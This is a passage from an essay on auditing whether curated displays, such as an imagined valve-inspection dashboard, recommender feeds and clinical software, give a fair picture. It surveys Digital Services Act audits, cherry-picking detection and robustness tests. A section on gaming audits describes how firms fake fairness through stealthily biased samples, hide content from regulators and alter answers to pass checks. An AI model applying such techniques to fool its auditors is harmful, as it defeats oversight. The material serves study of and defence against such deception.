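The drawback is that people disagree about what is fair. A 1970s speech in the archive of the SEC Historical Society describes a dispute over whether "fairly" adds anything to the accounting rules. It quotes David James, a partner at the accounting firm Arthur Young, who thought the rules usually give a fair answer and that an experienced professional's common sense should prevail when they don't. In Simon's trial, the twelve jurors disagreed with eight experienced professionals who found the footnote acceptable. The trial judge said he would have been more lenient than the jury.

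### The Digital Services Act

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to explain in their terms and conditions the main parameters that determine what their recommender systems show. If a system offers several options, users must be able to choose between them. The largest platforms and search engines must also offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling the user. Every year, they must assess the risks that their services pose to society, including to public debate and health, and hire an independent auditor.

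If Article 27 applied to the valve dashboard, the manager would have to disclose that it lists only satisfactory reports. That would help the buyer, but the manager could still hide the other ninety reports.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how the yearly audits work. Before the audit starts, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to check its own compliance, and the auditor bases the audit criteria on them. For each duty, the auditor then concludes "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If a platform meets its own benchmarks but the auditor thinks they are poor, the auditor should conclude "positive with comments". One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion on the platform's legal duties negative.

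Two parts of the regulation do address selection. When the law requires a platform to publish information, the auditor must check that information for omissions that might make it misleading, which is close to the half-truth rule. The auditor's samples must also be representative. Under the regulation's preamble, the auditor should minimise the risk that a sample leads to a different conclusion from the one all the evidence would support. This nearly matches the definition of semantic integrity, but it applies to the auditor's evidence and not to the user's feed.

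Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, compared four reports from the first round of audits, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. The accounting firm EY had audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG had audited TikTok. On the duty to let users choose between recommender options, the auditors did quite different things:

- YouTube's auditors compared the recommendations before and after changing the settings, and concluded that the user's choice had an influence. They gave no measure of how much.
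- Facebook's and Instagram's auditors checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach. Their two reports were nearly identical.
- TikTok's auditors wrote that they could not get enough evidence about all the changes to the recommender during the period.

None of these tests concerned which posts a platform had left out.

TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted the limits of their work, while the other platforms received positive ones despite comparable difficulties. This discourages auditors from admitting gaps, because doing so can leave their clients worse off than ignoring them would. Under the regulation, an auditor who cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable confidence is supposed to explain why instead, and a "negative" conclusion is meant for cases where the evidence shows that the platform broke the law.

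Audit results for advertising to children depend heavily on the benchmark. The law bars platforms from using profiling to target adverts at users whom they know "with reasonable certainty" to be under 18. Meta's auditors used the user's stated age as the test, so the platform can pass even if it treats a twelve-year-old who claims to be thirty as an adult. The law also leaves terms such as the "most significant" ranking criteria undefined, so platforms and auditors have had to define them themselves.

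Disclosures can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite an earlier study of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations. Accounts that had never posted a comment received the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos they saw. An auditor who relies on such explanations to understand the recommender will be misled along with the users.

The researchers think the method, which comes from financial auditing, is part of the problem. An auditor can check an approval procedure once and expect it to work the same way next month, but a recommender keeps changing as it learns from new data. They also worry that auditors may become dependent on the platforms that hire them. The researchers propose creating simulated users and recording what the recommender shows them, which would at least test the system's behaviour directly. This may not be enough, and *Agentic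 AI* (2026) leaves open whether the law's audit tools can reach the underlying systems at all.

Solarova and colleagues read only the public versions of the reports, and auditors may have improved since the first round. Platforms have to publish the reports, and the European Commission can use them when it supervises the platforms, according to a EUR-Lex summary. The Commission can also investigate for itself if it thinks a benchmark is too lenient.

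### Labels on clinical software

The US Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies health-records software. Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool, such as one that warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, has had to give users 31 "source attributes". Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) says they cover who built the tool and who paid for it, its intended use, its known limits, the data it learned from, and how well it performs. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) adds that developers must list the uses for which the tool is unsuitable and write the whole label in plain language.

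Some of these items, including the source of funding, were already required for ordinary alerts. An honest funding entry would have warned doctors about an alert like Practice Fusion's, which an opioid maker paid for, but it would not have shown them which recommendations from the official guidelines the alert left out. Similarly, an honest label on the valve dashboard would show the buyer who wrote the selection rule and what the list was for, but would include nothing about the ninety missing reports.

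In December 2025 ONC proposed to abolish the labels, along with 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. Reed Smith's *HTI-5 Proposal Signals Health IT Deregulation and FHIR-First Interoperability* gives two of ONC's reasons: nobody had demonstrated that the labels were clinically useful, and the White House wanted less regulation of AI. The final rule came out on 26 October 2026. Landi's (2026) *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* reports that it removed 14 criteria instead of 34. But the rule still abolishes the labels on 28 December 2026, along with developers' duty to apply risk management to predictive tools.

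ONC argued mainly that clinicians rarely opened the labels while treating patients. It also argued that the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and for the federal rule against discrimination. According to Nonalgorithmic, a large majority of public comments opposed the change. Some commenters pointed out that the people who actually read the labels were the hospital staff who buy software and oversee its safety. That seems right to me, because one purchasing committee that reads a label can protect hundreds of doctors who never open it. Many decision support tools also fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's reviews.

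Labels would be limited even if more people read them. Nonalgorithmic compares them with a Medicare pilot in which software helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In Texas the software approved 62 per cent of requests, and the figure rose to 84 per cent after clinicians reviewed the cases. The clinicians had reversed more than half of the cases that the software didn't approve. A label written before the tool went into use could not have shown this, because somebody had to review those cases.

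### Who sets the standard

The table shows how the valve dashboard would fare if each set of rules applied to it.

| Rules | Source of the standard | Who applies it | Result for the dashboard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-truth rule | The company's own statements | Investors, the SEC and the courts | Probably fails under the heading "Inspection history" |
| Fair presentation | Accounting rules and professional judgement, which a jury can overrule | Outside auditors every year, and courts if something goes wrong | Fails if the auditor knows the selection rule |
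| Digital Services Act | Duties set by law, with benchmarks from the platform | Auditors hired by the platform, then the European Commission | Probably passes once the manager discloses the selection rule |
| Health-software labels | Questions from the regulator, answers from the developer | Certifiers and the software's users | Passes if the label is complete |

The two standards that the dashboard would fail both depend on the impression the reader gets. In both leading cases, though, a court applied the standard only after investors had lost money, when the outcome was known. The other two standards, which the dashboard would pass, apply in advance, but they leave much of the content to the company under examination.

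A regulator can avoid this trade-off when it knows beforehand which facts readers need or which factor would mislead them. Item 303 requires companies to disclose known business trends, the old airline rules forbade displays that ranked flights by airline, and Directive 203 requires analysts to report contrary evidence and disagreements. The trade-off is harder to avoid for a general-purpose dashboard or feed, because the regulator doesn't know what question the user will ask.

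The user does know, and she may be able to set the standard. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again whenever the developer updates the model. The valve buyer's company could likewise require its software supplier to show how many reports each list leaves out and how many of those are unfavourable. If the supplier didn't, a security auditor could report a broken commitment without having to decide what a fair list looks like.

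## Audit criteria for semantic integrity

An auditor can only test requirements that someone has spelled out, so a contract that requires "a fair list" gives her little to test. The eight criteria in the table are a new proposal that combines methods from accounting, intelligence work, statistics and cryptography. No standard seems to contain all eight.

| Criterion | Requirement | Test | Evidence needed | How it can fail |
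|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and evidence population | The operator declares what question the display answers and which records bear on it | Compare the declaration with how people use the display | The declaration and interviews with users | The operator words the question so that bad news falls outside it |
| Completeness | The archive holds every record in that population | Trace from an outside list, such as inspectors' invoices, to the archive | A list that the operator does not control | Inspections that nobody ordered leave no invoice |
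| Representativeness | The records on display resemble the population in the ways that matter | Compare them with random draws | Access to the whole archive | A curator matches the features under test and slants another |
| Selection rule and interests | The operator publishes the rule, its author and the author's interests before using it | Rerun the rule, and check its date and any payments | Dated rule, program code, contracts | Someone tries many rules and publishes the most convenient |
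| Stability | Other reasonable selections and orders lead to the same decision | Vary them and count how often the decision holds | The archive and the user's threshold for deciding | Someone slants the list of alternatives |
| Independence | Repeated or linked reports do not count as separate evidence | Trace each record to whoever observed, ordered and paid for it | Commissioning and payment records | The sources hide a common origin |
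| Dissent and caveats | Objections and doubts in the sources reach the reader | List those in a sample of sources and look for each on the display | Source records and earlier drafts | The operator adds a standard warning that nobody reads |
| Outcomes | The operator compares decisions with what happened later | Compare how sure users were with how often they were right | Records of users' confidence and of results | Nobody learns how the rejected options would have turned out |

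The audit result depends on the question the manager declares the valve dashboard to answer. If the question is "What does a good inspection look like?", ten satisfactory reports are a good answer. If it is "Should we renew this contract?", they are a poor answer, because the evidence population is every inspection of the supplier's factory in, say, the last five years. The buyer should have to approve the wording of the question, because she knows what she uses the dashboard for.

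### Publishing the rule before using it

A buyer who knows the selection rule and what its author stands to gain can discount what she sees, but a manager can also pick the rule after looking at the results. Suppose he says the software draws ten reports at random, using 1,204 as the seed for its random-number generator. The auditor runs the rule and gets the same ten reports as the buyer, all favourable. The manager may have tried every seed from 1 to 1,204, which would have given him about an even chance of finding such a draw.

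*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) examines a similar form of manipulation. A counterfactual explanation tells people what would have changed a decision about them. For example, a bank might tell a rejected applicant that another £2,000 of income would have got her the loan. Several explanations may be true of the same refusal, so the bank can choose the one least embarrassing to itself. The study concludes that this cherry-picking can look just like ordinary variation, even when the provider is very open about its methods. Rerunning the stated procedure doesn't prove that the provider followed it or considered no other explanations. The study therefore recommends setting constraints beforehand instead of relying on checks afterwards.

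For the dashboard, the manager could publish the rule before the reports arrive and take the starting number from something he can't control, such as next Saturday's lottery. An entry in a transparency log would prove when he published the rule. These steps don't prevent him from using an openly slanted rule, such as "satisfactory reports only", so the auditor also has to examine what the rule selects.

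### Comparing the screen with a random draw

A random ten from the supplier archive would all be favourable about once in 1,700 draws, so the dashboard fails a test of representativeness. Setting the limit for such a test is harder. Suppose the auditor rejects only lists so favourable that they would come up less than once in 100 random draws. A list with nine favourable reports would fail, because nine or more come up about once in 130 draws, but a list with eight would pass, because eight or more come up about once in 22. A manager who knows the limit will show eight, which is still enough to persuade a buyer who takes the list for a random sample.

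An auditor can detect biased selection of authentic reports by pooling the lists shown for different suppliers. If the software covers twenty suppliers, each with an archive that is half favourable, and shows ten reports for each, eight of them favourable, the pooled lists will contain 160 favourable reports out of 200. Random selection would give about 100, and hardly ever more than 120.

An honest list can fail the test if the factory has improved, because the ten most recent reports might all be favourable. An unfair list can also pass, because the share of favourable reports is only one feature. A manager could show five good reports and five bad ones, choosing bad ones that complain about late paperwork rather than burst valves. Someone who understands valves has to tell the auditor which features to compare.

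### Dropping a few records

Some conclusions rest on a handful of records. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, measure this dependence by finding the smallest share of the data whose removal would reverse a result. Trying every combination takes too long. There are about a billion ways to drop four records from 400, and testing them at one second each would take 33 years.

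The shortcut gives every record a weight of 1 and calculates how much the result would change if that weight fell slightly. The software sorts the records by this influence and removes the most influential ones until it predicts that the result will reverse. It then reruns the full analysis without them. If the result reverses, the weakness is confirmed, even if the approximation was rough. Failing to find such a set is less conclusive, because the approximation works best when few records are removed.

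Published economics studies varied in how well they did on this test. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for places in Medicaid, the US public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, and researchers compared the health of winners and losers. For most of the health results, removing less than 1 per cent of the sample could produce a statistically significant result in the opposite direction. In a study of small loans in Mexico, a single observation out of 16,500 determined whether the loans seemed to raise or lower household profits. Other results held after the removal of 5 or even 10 per cent of the data. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) applies the same measure to studies of gene activity in cells.

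A large sample does not protect a finding against selective exclusion of records. Suppose a scheme raises the weekly income of 100,000 people by £2 on average, with individual changes normally distributed and a standard deviation of £100. The standard error is about 32p, so the gain is about six standard errors above zero, too large to put down to chance. Leaving out the 1,000 people who gained most turns it into an average loss of about 70p. An official who found a plausible reason to exclude that 1 per cent of the records could therefore reverse the finding. Broderick and colleagues advise more caution in applying such results to somewhat different populations, but don't suggest discarding them.

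This test gives false reassurance about the supplier dashboard. Suppose again that the buyer will renew if she is at least 80 per cent sure that the supplier is sound. Ten favourable reports make her 99 per cent sure, and she could lose any seven of them and still be just over 80 per cent sure. Hand-picked evidence will often pass this test, because the curator has already removed whatever would weaken it. To test the dashboard properly, the auditor has to bring in records that it doesn't show.

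### Moving the window

Database researchers apply a similar check to political claims that are true but suspiciously convenient. In a 2007 Republican presidential debate, Rudy Giuliani said that adoptions in New York City "went up 65 to 70 percent" when he was mayor. *Toward Computational Fact-Checking* (Wu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2014) traces the figure to a comparison of 1996–2001 with 1990–1995, which shows an increase of 66.5 percent. The claim is correct, but Giuliani was in office from 1994 to 2001, so the earlier period includes his first two years.

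Wu and colleagues treat Giuliani's claim as a database query with three adjustable settings: the length of the two periods, how many years apart they start, and the year the later one ends. Giuliani compared six-year periods that started six years apart, the later ending in 2001. The software tries other combinations and gives each one two scores.

The first score is relative strength, r/r₀ − 1, where r₀ is the ratio behind the claim, here 1.665, and r is the ratio under the new settings. Comparing the start of Giuliani's time in office with the end gives a rise of 17 per cent, so its relative strength is 1.17/1.665 − 1, or about −0.30. The other score, sensibility, measures how natural and relevant the new settings are. Gaps of four or eight years score well because a mayor's term lasts four years, while thirteen-year periods and comparisons from the 1970s score badly. The best counterarguments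 use sensible settings that weaken the claim a lot. When the researchers kept the six-year periods and varied the other two settings, the vast majority of alternatives weakened Giuliani's claim.

*On Detecting Cherry-picked Trendlines* (Asudeh, Jagadish and colleagues, 2020) gives approximate yearly figures for adoptions. They rose from 3,600 in 1996 to 4,000 in 1997, then fell every year to 2,700 in 2001. Within the six years Giuliani chose, the total for the second half was 16 per cent lower than for the first.

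They propose a single score, which they call support:

support = valid alternative comparisons that agree with the claim / all valid alternative comparisons

The main example is the claim that northern summers are colder than winters. It was 58°F in Ann Arbor, Michigan, on 18 August 2012 and 66°F on 15 March, so two genuine readings support it. When summer days were compared with winter days in the same city, for 36 cities, the claim's support was below 0.018 overall, and ranged by city from under 0.0001 in Vancouver to 0.1 in Beersheba, Israel.

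The score depends on which comparisons count as valid. This test treated winter as ending on 1 March, which excluded the March reading that inspired the claim. Asudeh and colleagues leave such choices to people who know the subject and say they will not find them difficult. Such people can probably define a season easily, but would probably find it harder to decide which comparisons are valid for a mayor's record.

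Support is easy to calculate for the dashboard. The buyer needs at least eight favourable reports out of ten to be 80 per cent sure. Of all possible sets of ten reports from the archive, 4.6 per cent contain eight or more favourable ones, so the decision to renew has a support of 0.046. An auditor can calculate this figure without knowing anything about valves, but she would need advice on whether every set of ten is a reasonable alternative.

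*MithraDetective* (Nagafuchi, Lin and colleagues, 2020) builds on this work with a working tool that computes support. *On Detecting Cherry-picked Generalizations* (2021) extends the idea to broad statements that hide subgroups where the opposite is true. *Finding Convincing Views to Endorse a Claim* (2024) reverses the task by starting with a claim that is false for a whole database and searching for natural-seeming parts of the data where it is true. This helps people understand how cherry-picking works, but it would be equally useful for doing it.

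The most ambitious version, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026), used AI agents to reanalyse ten published studies from a management journal, varying the analysis instead of the time window. One agent listed the choices that a reasonable analyst could have made. Another rejected the invalid ones and set the significance test before anyone had seen a result. A third ran the remaining combinations, and a fourth checked its work. For one of the ten studies, 95 per cent of the valid alternatives kept the direction of the published effect, but only 3 per cent also kept it statistically significant. Five of the ten papers claimed that their results were robust in some respect, but their own data contradicted the claim.

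### Sources, caveats and outcomes

If all ten favourable reports are based on one inspector's visit, they provide only as much evidence as one report, and the buyer should be 62 per cent sure of the supplier instead of 99. The auditor should therefore ask who hired each inspector, who paid them, and whether the later inspectors had read the earlier reports.

The last question matters because people and software copy each other. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao had 150 AI agents test the same six hypotheses on the same stock-market data. The agents' estimates differed, and written reviews by other AI agents barely changed the spread. Then each agent read the five top-rated reports, and most of the disagreement disappeared, largely through imitation. Someone who saw only the final reports might think 150 analysts had reached the same answer independently.

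Caveats are easiest to keep if they are attached to the data. In a submission to the US government, *Response to RFI on Federal Priorities for Information Integrity Research and Development*, Sandia National Laboratories (2022) names four attributes that should stay with data when software combines or models it: when it was collected, where it came from, how certain the source is, and how precise it is. Software can check that those four fields are present, but a person has to read the records to notice that an inspector wrote "acceptable for low pressure only" and the summary kept only "acceptable".

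Comparing decisions with outcomes is the only one of the eight tests that directly shows whether people decided well, but small slants take a long time to detect. If buyers are typically 90 per cent sure of their suppliers and only 80 per cent of the suppliers prove sound, 20 contracts will produce about 16 good suppliers instead of 18, which could easily be bad luck. After 200 contracts, 160 instead of 180 would be hard to attribute to luck. The auditor also has to choose her measure carefully. Sandia National Laboratories gives the example of software that sorts relevant information from irrelevant. If 90 per cent of the information is irrelevant, software that labels everything irrelevant is 90 per cent accurate but misses all the relevant information.

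### How operators game audits

All of these tests assume that the auditor sees what users see. *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara, 2019) shows that an audited organisation can make unfair decisions look fair if it chooses the sample. Suppose a lender has approved 300 of 500 men and 150 of 500 women. As proof that it is fair, it publishes 200 genuine cases, made up of 100 men and 100 women, with 45 approvals in each group.

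An auditor might catch a careless lender, since approved women will be over-represented in the sample and may be richer than the lender's female applicants in general. Fukuchi and colleagues therefore wrote an algorithm that fixes the approval counts and then picks individual cases so that ages, incomes and other features stay as close as possible to the full data. It takes seconds for a few thousand records. They proved a limit on how well one standard statistical test can detect the bias, even for a checker who knows the true distribution. In experiments on synthetic and real data, their biased samples looked fair and were hard to tell from honest ones, so the method is in effect semantic manipulation that deceives the auditor.

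An auditor can avoid relying on data the organisation has selected by choosing the cases herself, but then the organisation may find out what she is looking for. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a public library of its adverts, and Japanese regulators searched it for scams. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh et al., 2026) summarises a Reuters investigation which found that Meta tracked the keywords and celebrity names the regulators used, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scam adverts that came up. Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, reports that documents show Meta working to make scam ads "not findable". A Meta spokesperson denied any intention to mislead and said that fewer scams in the library meant fewer on the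 platform, according to Identity Week's *Meta removes discoverable scam ads from regulators view according to Reuters*. The deletions did remove real scams, but once a company cleans up the results of particular searches, regulators can no longer use those searches to judge how many scams remain elsewhere.

A lender can pass an audit by falsifying only a few answers. Suppose an auditor sends the lender 400 test cases, 200 men and 200 women, and limits the gap between their approval rates. If the true gap is one percentage point over the limit, the lender can hide the excess by changing two answers, since each answer moves one group's rate by half a point.

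Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the test cases in a larger set. The lender has to answer 2,000 cases and commit to its answers cryptographically. The auditor then looks up 400 of them by private information retrieval, a technique for fetching entries from a database without revealing which ones. These include a few cases whose real answers she already knows from ordinary use of the service. If she has five such cases and the lender fails to recognise 80 per cent of them, then by the paper's formulas she has a 2 per cent chance of catching it when it changes two answers out of 400, and a 37 per cent chance when it changes 220 out of 2,000.

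The improvement may be smaller than that. Changing 220 answers is enough to make the lender 95 per cent sure of passing, but the theorem does not show that it needs to change that many, and a lender willing to take more risk could change far fewer. On three real data sets, the formulas often roughly doubled the usual chance of detection, but the chance stayed very small in a case where the smallest group made up only 8 per cent of the data.

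An auditor of the valve dashboard could use a simpler version. She could ask the operator for the lists it shows for every supplier, examine a secret selection of them, and compare some with buyers' earlier screenshots.

An auditor should also keep some of her expectations secret. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) studies auditors who check a company's answers against what they already know about the task. If the company knows which answers the auditor would find plausible, it can always pick answers that are both plausible and fair, and so look honest. The auditor can still publish the audit criteria, just as exam boards publish a syllabus but keep the questions secret.

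People will still game a published criterion. *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) considers a regulator that uses software to score posts for harmfulness and limits a feed's average score. Suppose a harmful post scores 0.85 in one wording and 0.10 in another, and the limit is 0.20. The platform could fill the whole feed with the second wording and pass. The paper proposes grouping versions that mean the same thing and giving each one the highest score in its group. The post then scores 0.85 however the platform words it, and can take up at most 24 per cent of the feed. This has been tested only on synthetic data. A manager could game the dashboard's criteria similarly, for instance by asking inspectors to replace "unfavourable" with "follow-up advised".

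### The auditor as arbiter of truth

An auditor who judges meaning helps decide what the question is, which records bear on it and which alternatives are reasonable, and she could slant any of these decisions. When the CIA withdrew or revised 19 reports in 2026, outsiders had no way to rule out such slanting.

Auditors also select which data to check and report. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) explains that fact checkers, including the British charity Full Fact, choose claims that seem worth checking rather than a random sample, and don't publish every result. Their published work therefore leans towards claims that turned out false or misleading. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but readers who took the published checks as typical of public debate would be misled, even though the articles are accurate.

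Most of the criteria compare a display with the operator's records, not with the truth, so the auditor can report that only 4.6 per cent of possible selections would support renewing the valve contract without judging the supplier. She can also choose displays at random to audit and publish the ones that pass.

Where an auditor has to use judgement, she can show how much the result depends on it. Burnat and Davidson would have the regulator publish its groups of equivalent posts, how confident its reviewers were about each pairing, and how the result changes without the disputed pairings. An auditor of the dashboard could publish the result for two years of inspections and for five. If the dashboard fails on both, the choice of period hardly matters. If it passes on one and fails on the other, she should say so and let the buyer decide which period is relevant.

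This answers the objection for valves, but only partly for a political briefing or a social media feed, where people may not agree on the question. A pass or fail there would mostly express the auditor's view, so she would do better to publish the range of results without a verdict. Using a language model wouldn't make the audit neutral. *Cherry-pick Override* gave models instructions that included a separate verdict for claims that are literally true but leave out important context, and the models still used it too rarely.

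### Cost

Checking alternatives used to take a great deal of work. Gao and Xiao cite a finance project in which 164 research teams tested the same hypotheses, using about 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao's own method took hours of computer time and tens of dollars per paper. Support scores take even less computer time. Asudeh and colleagues computed one over ten million records in 46 seconds.

In the pilot, however, cheap agents explored a narrower range of methods than human researchers do, and different models consistently favored different methods. An audit that used a single model to list the alternatives might miss the one that mattered.

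People's time is now probably the main expense. Somebody has to interview users, agree on the question and look into each failure, including those with an innocent explanation. That work is hard to justify for a screen that helps one office choose its stationery, but easier for a clinical alert that fires 230 million times, as Practice Fusion's did, or a dashboard that guides decisions on large contracts.

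### What a security audit could adopt now

A security auditor could already test completeness by comparing the records with an outside list. She could also check that the operator published the selection rule and its author's name before using the rule, that each record still has its date, source, certainty and precision attached, and that the screen shows how many records it leaves out. Checking the author's interests would mean reviewing contracts and payments, which accountants are more used to doing. The operator would have to write these requirements into its policies or customer contracts to give her something to audit against.

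Checking representativeness and stability requires an expert at the start. Once a valve engineer has listed the relevant features and reasonable alternatives, the security auditor can rerun the calculations every month. Without that list, the auditor might compare the ratings and not notice that four of the missing reports describe burst valves.

The other four criteria need subject knowledge throughout. An engineer can tell whether the declared question is the one buyers face, whether two inspectors relied on the same pressure test, and whether a missing caveat would have changed the decision. Judging outcomes also takes a statistician and enough time to see how the contracts turn out. For the valve dashboard, this might take a few days of an engineer's time before launch and another day or two each year, once the firm knows which suppliers have performed badly.
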